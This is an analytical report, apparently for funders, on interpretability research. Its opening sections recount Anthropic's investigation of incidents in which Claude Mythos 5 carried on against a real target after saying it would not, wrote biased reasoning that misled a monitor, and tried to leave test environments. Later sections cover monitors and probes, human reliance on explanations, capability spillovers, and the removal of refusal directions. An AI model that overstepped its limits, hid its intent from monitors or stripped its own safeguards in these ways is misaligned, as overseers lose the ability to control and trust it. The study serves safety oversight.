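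Anthropic points out that a description of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing", may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The comparison in the last row should help with this, but the comparison group may be very small. The researchers asked the research model 300 times whether it would proceed against a real target. It said no 225 times, but carried on anyway in 210 of those cases and did not in the other 15. If those 15 were the comparison group, a signal that appears in 5 percent of cases would be missing from all of them about half the time by chance.

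Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but written reasoning had misled the company in July.

The investigation did not find a definite root cause for the biased reasoning either. The best lead came from comparing versions of the model. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the one without the exercises, partly because staff found it much more usable, and now thinks removing them was a mistake. Biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with higher being worse, averaged about 4.1 in the released model and about 2.8 in a later version with a wider set of such exercises, a comparison that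 did not require looking inside either model.

### Anthropic's team changes direction

In December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind's team stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of how networks function, but over the past year had moved towards research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including work on how models generalise.

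The 18 months, counted from the announcement, end in June 2028. Amodei aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which falls within that period, but the new priorities are narrower than his aim.

The two teams did not reach the same conclusion independently. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the case studies that influenced his thinking.

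Lindsey gives the recent incidents as one reason for the change. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is a natural way to study that. The Mythos 5 case is good evidence that people need an answer, but much weaker evidence that current tools can provide one. Another reason is that the main alternative, reading what a model writes, may be getting worse.

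### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

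This is evidence of a decline but not of a collapse. Both developers compared a new model only with their own earlier ones, and a model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning may still write down most of it when it plans something complicated. Segerie's hypothesis that a catastrophic plan would need written reasoning is less secure than it was in 2023, though these results do not refute it.

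The Mythos 5 incident shows that written reasoning can also mislead a reader. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, over the record of the incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

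Having the monitor ignore the model's reasoning is a simple black-box remedy, but it doesn't always work. The same monitor caught the research model incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. When shown just the actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing. White-box monitoring could help when neither the text nor the actions reveal the problem. Developers already use some white-box monitoring. For example, activation probes are the first layer of the internal monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

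White-box tools become more valuable when reading a model's reasoning catches less misbehavior, even if the tools do not improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 episodes. Reading its reasoning catches 90 of them, and a probe catches 60 percent of the other 10, so the probe adds six. If reading the reasoning later catches only 50, a probe that still catches 60 percent of the rest adds 30.

How much this matters depends on the other safeguards. Suppose spending limits, isolation and restricted permissions prevent harm in 95 percent of episodes, regardless of the monitors. The probe then prevents 0.3 harmful episodes at first and 1.5 after the decline. That is still a fivefold increase, but both numbers are small.

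People who hold the normal-technology view expect those outer controls to keep working, and the incidents give them some support. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also found that its new monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, reliably catch this behaviour.

On the transformative view, the outer controls will eventually fail against much more capable systems, so the relevant numbers are closer to the 6 and the 30. The decline also undermines one of the best arguments against spending more on interpretability, which is that reading chains of thought would bring easier gains, as both Nanda and Segerie had expected.

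The decline matters less on the other two views. Yudkowsky never trusted written reasoning, and even with a better detector, nobody would know how to build a safe superintelligence. The detector might help justify a halt if models stopped writing down incriminating things. On the present-harms view, the decline is a reason to distrust a language model's account of why it rejected a job application, but a probe for hidden misconduct would not give the applicant a better explanation.

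### The fault in GPT-4o

Some faults can be detected from a model's behavior alone. The standard example is the excessive flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI fixed in 2025, apparently without mechanistic analysis. Potts calls flattery "safety-adjacent" and not necessarily a safety problem. He wrote that if interpretability had played a meaningful role in that episode, he would have been convinced that combining it with safety work was going to succeed.

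OpenAI could manage without white-box methods because the excessive praise was visible in the replies, and it could change the training without knowing whether the model represented that praise as sincere. Mythos 5 is a better candidate for these methods because what it wrote didn't match what it did.

Even so, people dealt with the two cases in much the same way. In the Mythos 5 case, they found the incidents by searching transcripts, got the clearest evidence about the model's conduct from replays, and are relying mainly on changes to training to remedy its biased reasoning. White-box tools provided supporting evidence, which is more than they are known to have done for GPT-4o but less than Potts hoped for.

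OpenAI still relies on behaviour to measure alignment. It says it currently invests in fixed sets of tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It uses probes as an alarm on internal use, but doesn't present them as a measure of alignment. Potts recommended a similar division of work, with analysis of activations supporting behavioural testing.

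### What outsiders can check

Anthropic trained and sells the models, and it also built many of the tools, carried out the investigation and wrote the report. It has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can build on its analysis. Outside researchers can use the transcript to check how the model reasoned and acted, but they can't repeat the white-box analysis without access to the model's activations. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says METR's access includes transcripts and conversations with employees, but doesn't mention activations.

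Nobody outside the companies knows how many white-box analyses found nothing useful and went unpublished. If a team tries ten analyses and reports only the two that worked, readers will think the tools are far more reliable than they are. Anthropic's record is somewhat reassuring, since the company has published results it considered inconclusive and disclosed a training decision it regrets. Its *Alignment* page also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models. The company plans a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what to report. Those criteria would have to cover failed analyses as well as incidents to reduce selective reporting.

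No developer has reported assessing the same model with and without white-box tools, so it is hard to say which published conclusions depended on them. A substitute that takes little extra work is possible. Before seeing any white-box results, reviewers could record whether they would release the model and what they would retrain, and afterward record what the results changed. Several years of such records with no changed decisions would be a strong argument for putting additional money into better test scenarios instead. If the results led a developer to hold back even one model that was in fact dangerous, that could justify much of the past spending on interpretability.

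## Studies of whether explanations help people judge reliability

A doctor with a risk score or an official with an automated fraud alert has to decide whether to act on a single model output. Far more people make such decisions than inspect a model before its release. On the normal-technology and present-harms views, much of the value of interpretability depends on whether explanations help these people tell sound outputs from bad ones. Researchers have tested this on thousands of volunteers. Most of the tests used highlighted inputs or written reasons, not circuits or sparse autoencoders, so they provide little evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

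### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

People show appropriate reliance when they accept an AI system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. Suppose officials decide 100 benefit claims, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the AI's advice is correct on 80 of them. The table gives invented counts for officials who see only the advice and for officials who also see an explanation.

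| Invented counts | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 60 | 68 |
| Right advice, rejected | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

With the explanation, the officials accept the system's advice on 86 claims instead of 70, and a survey might well find that they trust the system more. But they make no more correct decisions than before, because the advice is right on eight of the 16 additional claims and wrong on the other eight. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting all of the advice.

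People can make more correct decisions without becoming better at judging reliability. If the explanation had made officials accept eight more of the 80 right answers and two more of the 20 wrong ones, they would have made 76 correct decisions, six more than without it. But their acceptance rate would have risen by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. A study has to report the two rates separately to show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

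Some researchers also ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed important features, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1 to 25 percent compared with no explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that there is little research on how valid they are across fields.

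### DARPA's first programme

DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the new American interpretability programme, ran an earlier one on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha describe its goal in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* as helping users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's alerts to report and operators deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

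Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the eleven, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. Eleven contracts of that size would total about $88 million, though the other teams may have received quite different amounts.

The testing plan was good. Each team was to compare people under four conditions: using its system with full explanations, with partial explanations or with none, and using a standard system that could not explain itself. The teams would measure whether users liked the explanations, and also whether they could predict what the system would do, performed better and trusted it when they should.

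About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, some 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. They had found some evidence that training a system to explain itself can make it more accurate, because the explanations give it more to learn from. The psychology team did not manage to build a working computer model of how people understand explanations, a goal the managers admitted had been too ambitious. The managers had also dropped a plan to have every team work on one of two common problems. Dropping it let the teams explore more ideas but made their results harder to compare.

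By then the managers considered an AI catastrophe remote, so the programme is a real example of a funder paying for explanations because of their ordinary uses. It did not settle the central question about those uses.

### Experiments on people's decisions

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions with an AI system that explained its advice than alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have helped. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

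Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for an answer to the test question. After screening, each group had about 100 people.

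On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the standard explanation reached 88 percent. The one-point difference could be due to chance, but with groups this large, the explanation probably did not raise accuracy by more than about a point. Highlights that a researcher chose by hand did not significantly improve on automatic ones.

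On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the overall figures did not show. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could see most of the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less.

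*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports more encouraging results and attributes them to people weighing the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, and reduced it more when they made the AI's mistake easier to see. By this account, highlighting a few words in a short review saves the reader almost no work, while telling a doctor which of 60 pages of notes mentions an allergy saves a great deal because the doctor can check that page directly.

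Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as an effect size:

effect size = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (measured in Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), also found no significant difference between people's decisions with and without explanations.

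The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. One experiment tested two tasks with the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations would be least useful to the people who most need help judging the AI's advice.

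A meta-analysis can miss a benefit that exists only for certain tasks or kinds of explanation, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to look for combinations of the two. Their result is a reason not to expect explanations to help in general, but it isn't evidence against a tool that has passed its own trial.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can follow any answer with fluent reasons that may not describe the computation that produced it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without checking their facts or logic. The paper proposes giving supporting reasons only when a user's trust is low, because the main danger then is that the user will reject good advice.

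The newest large synthesis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, and combined 1,955 results from them. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

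This could mean that explanations have become more useful, but the comparison is between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better models. An explanation could also increase the gain over people alone only by making people more likely to follow an AI that performs better than they do, as in the invented case with 76 correct decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they treat such differences as ideas for further experiments. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

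*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one. The uncertainty range for the second figure is roughly 32 to 44 percent, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

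Access to the evidence behind an answer may be more useful than an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more often reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. Both relationships were weak, and they do not establish a cause, because sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people to see either the evidence or the explanation.

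### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation can also fail because it doesn't reflect what the model does. Many tools for image classifiers produce a saliency map, which is a heat map meant to show the parts of the image that mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these tools by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

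A model with two pixels and two weights is enough to show how a map can fail to change:

output = weight₁ × pixel₁ + weight₂ × pixel₂

The simplest map is the gradient, which shows how much the output changes when each pixel changes. In this example, the gradient consists of the two weights. If the weights are 3 and 1, the map is (3, 1). Replacing them with random weights of 0.2 and −2 changes the map to (0.2, −2).

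Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. If the first pixel is bright (5) and the second is black (0), randomising the model changes the map from (15, 0) to (1, 0). Both maps highlight only the first pixel, although the randomised model is far more sensitive to the second. Similarly, the outline of a bird can remain in the map of a real image after randomisation has erased everything the network learned about birds.

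Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so the network could only memorise which label went with each image. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A doctor might find a scan highlighted this way convincing even if the diagnoses in the training data had been assigned at random.

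*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and Guided Backpropagation passed. The method may therefore be more useful than it had seemed, but a user with a new task cannot assume it will work. Developers of newer methods now run the test themselves, and both *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) report that their maps change when the network's weights are randomised. This is progress, but the test is easy to pass. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless static would also pass, because the static would change with the weights.

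### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A study of pneumonia detection shows how explanations can help specialists investigate a fault. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above one without. This probability was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

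About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. Someone who rated every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image would have scored 0.861 without examining the lungs. Recognising the hospital was therefore a very effective shortcut for these images, but it didn't help with the images from Indiana.

To test whether a network could take the shortcut, the researchers trained another network to identify the institution each image came from, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Heat maps showed that the corners of the images were especially informative, and in some images the network had picked out a metal token that technicians place on the patient. When the researchers trained pneumonia detectors on sets of images in which the disease was equally common at both institutions, performance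 no longer dropped detectably in Indiana.

The heat maps helped, but the researchers found the fault by testing on images from elsewhere, and their best evidence of its cause came from changing the disease rates. The heat maps came from the network that named institutions, so they show that the token was available as a clue, not that the pneumonia detector used it. They did give the researchers something concrete to look for in other collections of X-rays, and they showed that removing the token wouldn't be enough, because many other parts of the image also revealed the institution.

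### Confidence scores, local tests and monitoring

A hospital that wants to know when to trust such a detector has cheaper options, such as showing the detector's confidence. A system is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. The network that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews was poorly calibrated at first, so they adjusted its confidence scores to match its record on labelled examples. This standard procedure doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

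People who saw these confidence scores did about as well as people who also saw explanations. That makes the scores a better investment than explanations, but they are not proven to help, because Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing confidence made no significant difference either. Scores calibrated at one hospital can also be wrong at another. A score that correctly indicates a one-in-three chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai could be far too high at a hospital where only one image in 100 shows the disease.

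A hospital can measure a system's reliability on local patients by running it on past cases whose outcomes are known and counting the errors. With 400 cases and an accuracy of 80 percent, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. But if only 40 of those patients had the disease, the margin for the share of sick patients the system catches is about 12 points. A small clinic may therefore need to pool its records with others.

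The hospital also has to monitor the system in use, because a new scanner or a change in its patients could make it less accurate than it was in local tests. The monitoring results can be misleading if doctors act on the alerts, because a correct warning may look like a false alarm in the record when the patient is treated and recovers.

None of these methods explains why a system fails. Hospital data showed the failures of Epic's sepsis tool, for example, but someone had to examine the inputs to find that the tool relied on antibiotic prescriptions. Testing first and then using explanations to investigate failures makes sense, especially because a hospital can pay for a few investigations more easily than it can train every doctor to interpret heat maps.

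### What a funder who doubts catastrophe could buy

For a funder with the normal-technology view, the evidence gives little reason to spend more on general-purpose explanations for users. It gives more reason to fund local testing, shared patient records and monitoring, and to put some money into tools that help specialists diagnose faults. The funder could still back an explanation tool for a particular job if a trial showed that the tool helped people reject wrong advice.

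Such trials can be cheap. Even at $6.30 each, the average payment for the hardest task, paying the 1,626 people Bansal and colleagues recruited would have cost about $10,000, excluding staff time. A single DARPA contract cost nearly 800 times as much. Trials with doctors would cost far more than trials with online participants, but probably much less than developing a tool that doesn't work. Yet researchers in explainable AI rarely show that their systems make sense to people, according to Ashley Suh of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A funder could require a trial before paying for further development, and ask for separate results for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

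On the present-harms view, people also need explanations to contest decisions, a use these experiments do not measure. For that purpose, a funder should care most about whether an explanation is faithful to the system, so checks like those of Adebayo and colleagues are more relevant than surveys of trust. Where a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends works as well as an opaque one, there is no need to fund an explanation tool.

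## Evidence that interpretability research can do harm

In the worked example, resilience work became a better choice than interpretability if interpretability did even slight net harm under the hard-alignment view. Critics expect harm because understanding how models work may help companies build stronger ones sooner, and because misreading a model's internals may lead people to trust a system they should have held back.

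### From induction heads to a new kind of model

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to predict the next word. Attention compares each word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size. This takes much less computation for long texts, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse at language.

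The induction heads that Segerie and Potts discussed are part of a transformer's attention mechanism. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

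In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used that finding to work out what state space models lacked. In their induction-head task, a model has to repeat whatever followed a special symbol earlier. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". The table gives the percentage accuracy of small two-layer models.

| Type of model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
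|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 100 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78 |
| Random guessing | 5 | 25 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models had trouble recalling what came after a particular word and comparing words far apart, so they designed the H3 layer to do both. One memory holds the last few words, so the layer can detect that "2" came right after "a". A multiplication then stores "2" in a longer-lasting memory, and another retrieves it when "a" appears again.

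H3 also did well on ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, where a lower score means better prediction. A transformer scored 20.6, H3 scored 21.0, and the two older models scored 24.0 and 24.9. A model with two attention layers and H3 for the rest scored 19.6, better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so the layer designed around induction heads improved the score by only 0.2 when the model also had some ordinary attention.

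The influence of interpretability research on work to improve models is well documented. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, report in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that two papers on improving models cited induction heads as a core motivation, and that the papers' authors confirmed this.

H3 did worse in later tests. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), models had to remember up to 256 pairs, and H3 did much worse than the best alternatives. On one test of extracting information from documents, an H3 model with 362 million parameters was right 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a transformer of the same size.

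Their own design, BASED, combines ordinary attention over a small window of recent words with linear attention over the whole text. Linear attention in its simplest form also keeps a running summary:

new summary = old summary + key × value

answer = query × summary

Suppose "a" has the key (1, 0) and the value 2, and "b" has the key (0, 1) and the value 3. The summary, which is the sum of each key times its value, is (2, 3), and a query for "a" returns 2. Adding a third item with the key (0.7, 0.7) and the value 4 changes the summary to (4.8, 5.8), so the same query now returns 4.8. Arora and colleagues prove that any model with a running summary needs a larger summary when it has more to recall.

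BASED therefore improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. Its largest version, with about 1.35 billion parameters, generated text 24 times as fast as a comparable transformer and predicted text nearly as well. On the extraction test, it was right 24 percent of the time, while the transformer was right 73 percent of the time. Potts credits induction heads with both H3 and BASED, but the link to BASED is less direct because it depends on associative recall, a test that researchers had used before anyone described induction heads.

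### How much of this reached frontier models

Forms of attention that need less compute have since spread to very large models. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recent frontier models that use linear attention combine it with either a few layers of ordinary attention or attention over a sliding window. Kimi Linear has 20 linear layers out of 27, and Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every layer of ordinary attention (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026) and 69 linear layers (*DASC*, 2026).

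These hybrids resemble H3, which has two attention layers, and BASED, which has a small attention window, but the resemblance doesn't show that their designers needed either model. Linear attention is older than H3, and Fu and colleagues name it as one of their inspirations. The clearest connection between H3 and these hybrids is Mamba, a state space model that Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later developed with Albert Gu. Dao and Gu adapted part of H3's structure, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H models consist largely of Mamba-2 layers.

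Research on induction heads therefore probably contributed something to models now in use, mostly by helping them process long texts more efficiently. Nobody has measured how much sooner those models arrived as a result. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish enough detail about their architectures for outsiders to check whether those models benefited.

*Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented H3 as a real example of a danger that people had previously discussed mainly in theory. One commenter replied that researchers had also credited earlier interpretability work with improvements, but that none of that work had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. That defence was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now that large models include relatives of H3.

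Some companies now offer such improvements as a product. Goodfire, whose funding makes it the most visible company in the field, wants to replace trial and error in training with "intentional design". It hopes to trace faults to their causes, edit the mechanisms responsible and train small models to copy only the desired behaviour of large ones. It also expects interpretability to produce better methods for training and efficiency. All of this would help a company racing to build superintelligence as well as ordinary customers.

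### Soares's warning

Soares supports interpretability research and thinks the field should grow, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) he worries about what happens if it succeeds. He guessed that researchers were not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI. But if they come to understand models well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects them to find major ways to make models more capable before they learn how to make them safe. They would then need to start working in private before it was too late.

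Hobbhahn and Chan collected several other opinions in the same year, including one from a researcher who signed as Lucius and gave a reason to expect large gains. He thought safety required enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. He saw little sign that current architectures were near the limit of what the hardware and data allowed, since people had found them mostly by poorly informed guesswork. Anyone who understood a model that deeply would probably see how to build a better one.

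The usual reply is that interpretability has so far produced tiny gains compared with larger models, more data and more computing power. Hobbhahn and Chan agree that most progress has come from broad insights and trial and error, not from detailed knowledge of what networks do. This does little to reassure them, because they expect a tool's usefulness for improving models to be roughly proportional to its usefulness for aligning them. Interpretability may have been harmless only because it was weak. If so, its past record is weak evidence of what would happen if it succeeded, which is what Soares warns about. Trial and error also becomes more expensive as models grow, so companies may look to interpretability for ideas they once found by experiment.

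A better reply compares how much a finding helps alignment with how much it helps make AI stronger. In 2023 one commenter argued that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on making AI stronger, that a published finding would help the smaller field far more. A critic of interpretability research argued the opposite, that if strengthening models is easier than aligning them and more people are trying to do it, any finding that serves both purposes will probably be used more for strengthening them. But as another commenter pointed out, a task is often easy because there are many ways to do it, so one more adds little. A single workable method could matter much more for alignment, where there may be almost none.

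Stephen Casper noted that many techniques for making networks more readable make them perform worse. This makes accidental capability gains less likely, but it doesn't apply to discoveries like induction heads, which described existing models without changing them. Interpretability plausibly helps safety more than it speeds up AI development, but this is a judgement, since no study has measured both effects.

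### Why one gain can be good or bad

Suppose a finding brings a working audit forward by six months and more capable AI forward by one month.

On the normal-technology view, both changes are welcome. A model that reads long medical records at lower cost is useful, and hospitals adopt new systems slowly, so getting it a month earlier is unlikely to overwhelm anyone. This is why Potts can list H3 as a success and ask for more work like it.

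On the transformative view, the finding makes the audit ready five months earlier relative to the systems it has to inspect, which is valuable if the audit would otherwise have been a little late. If the finding brought both the audit and the AI systems forward by six months, the audit would be ready no earlier relative to those systems, and lawmakers would have six months less to prepare.

On the hard-alignment view, a better audit doesn't make superhuman AI safe, so the lost month reduces the time left to arrange a halt. The audit can make up for this only if its warnings make a halt more likely. Interpretability's payoff isn't necessarily negative on this view. Soares holds the view and still supports the research, partly because many people can work on it and make progress incrementally.

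Someone with the present-harms view might also object to the extra month because cheaper models would let firms automate more decisions before anyone had fixed the errors and biases in existing systems.

### False confidence

The other danger is false confidence, which can arise even if the research doesn't succeed. Barez and colleagues suggest it may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. They imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The report is true, but a reader may conclude that the model has no such circuit, even though one could exist in the 70 percent the team didn't examine.

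A wrong explanation can mislead even if coverage is good. Barez and colleagues describe three mistakes:

- An SAE reproduces a model's activations closely, and researchers assume that it has captured how the model computes them.
- A circuit is enough to produce a behaviour on the test examples, and researchers assume that no backup route exists. They remove the circuit, and the behaviour continues by another path.
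- A feature has a sensible name, and researchers assume that the model uses it in the way the name suggests.

Careful work on small networks has needed correction too. In 2023 researchers proposed an explanation of how small networks learned group operations, such as combining two rotations of a shape. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation. Experts needed three attempts to explain networks built for a single mathematical task, so a first explanation of how a commercial model decides whether to deceive someone deserves much less trust.

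Interpretability tools can also stop working without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering direction produces no error message when it loses its effect, for example because users write in new slang or another language. Developers can also weaken a detector by using internal signals as a training target, which can make those signals less informative.

### What a clean result justifies

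A numerical example shows how much reassurance a good detector can give. Suppose 1 percent of models have a certain hidden fault. A detector catches 90 percent of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. In 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 |

Ten of the 9,415 cleared models, or about 0.1 percent, have the fault, so a clean result makes the fault about nine times less likely than before the scan. That result is evidence only about this fault, and most of the reassurance comes from the fault already being rare. A flag by itself is also weak evidence, since only 15 percent of flagged models have the fault.

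The calculation depends on the 90 percent detection rate, which researchers usually measure on faults they planted. If the detector catches only 30 percent of faults that arise on their own, 70 of the 9,475 cleared models are faulty, or 0.7 percent. A clean result then reduces the risk by only about a quarter, but the developer would see the same clean report as if the detector caught 90 percent.

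The harm depends on whether people use the weaker detector alongside behavioural tests or instead of them. Suppose the tests catch 80 of the 100 faulty models. Adding the detector would reduce the number missed from 20 to 14, if the two methods make independent errors. Replacing the tests with the detector would increase the number missed to 70.

Even the detector that catches 90 percent of faults can do harm if a company removes other safeguards because of a clean result. If lifting the limits on a model's spending and permissions makes a fault ten times as damaging, the expected damage after a clean result is slightly higher than it was before the scan. On the normal-technology view, companies should keep those limits whatever the scan finds, so false confidence would do little damage. A developer who expects the limits to fail against more capable systems has more reason to rely on the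 scan and more to lose if it is wrong.

No developer has reported releasing a dangerous model because an internal scan found nothing wrong, so that harm is still hypothetical, but experiments have documented milder harms. In some of the experiments on reliance, people accepted more wrong advice when it came with an explanation. In the test with 56 altered models, steering towards honesty produced false confessions that misled the auditing agent. These experiments measured mistakes by volunteers and a software agent, not injuries to patients or customers.

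People also already misuse interpretability research to remove refusals from openly available models. They find the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and remove it. Ordinary fine-tuning can have much the same effect, so interpretability has added a convenient method for a kind of misuse that was already possible. Barez and colleagues also warn that attackers could use a published description of a safety circuit to write requests that avoid triggering it, but their example is hypothetical.

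### Keeping findings private

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers publish their work widely unless it might make AI more capable, in which case they should first show it to a few trusted people and organisations. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publication decisions to matter most, so several harmless publications would not show that the next major one was safe.

Soares would prefer a network of organisations that share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance AI. Lucius wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements early, because they might not have time to do so later. Casper thought that work too dangerous to publish often shouldn't be done at all.

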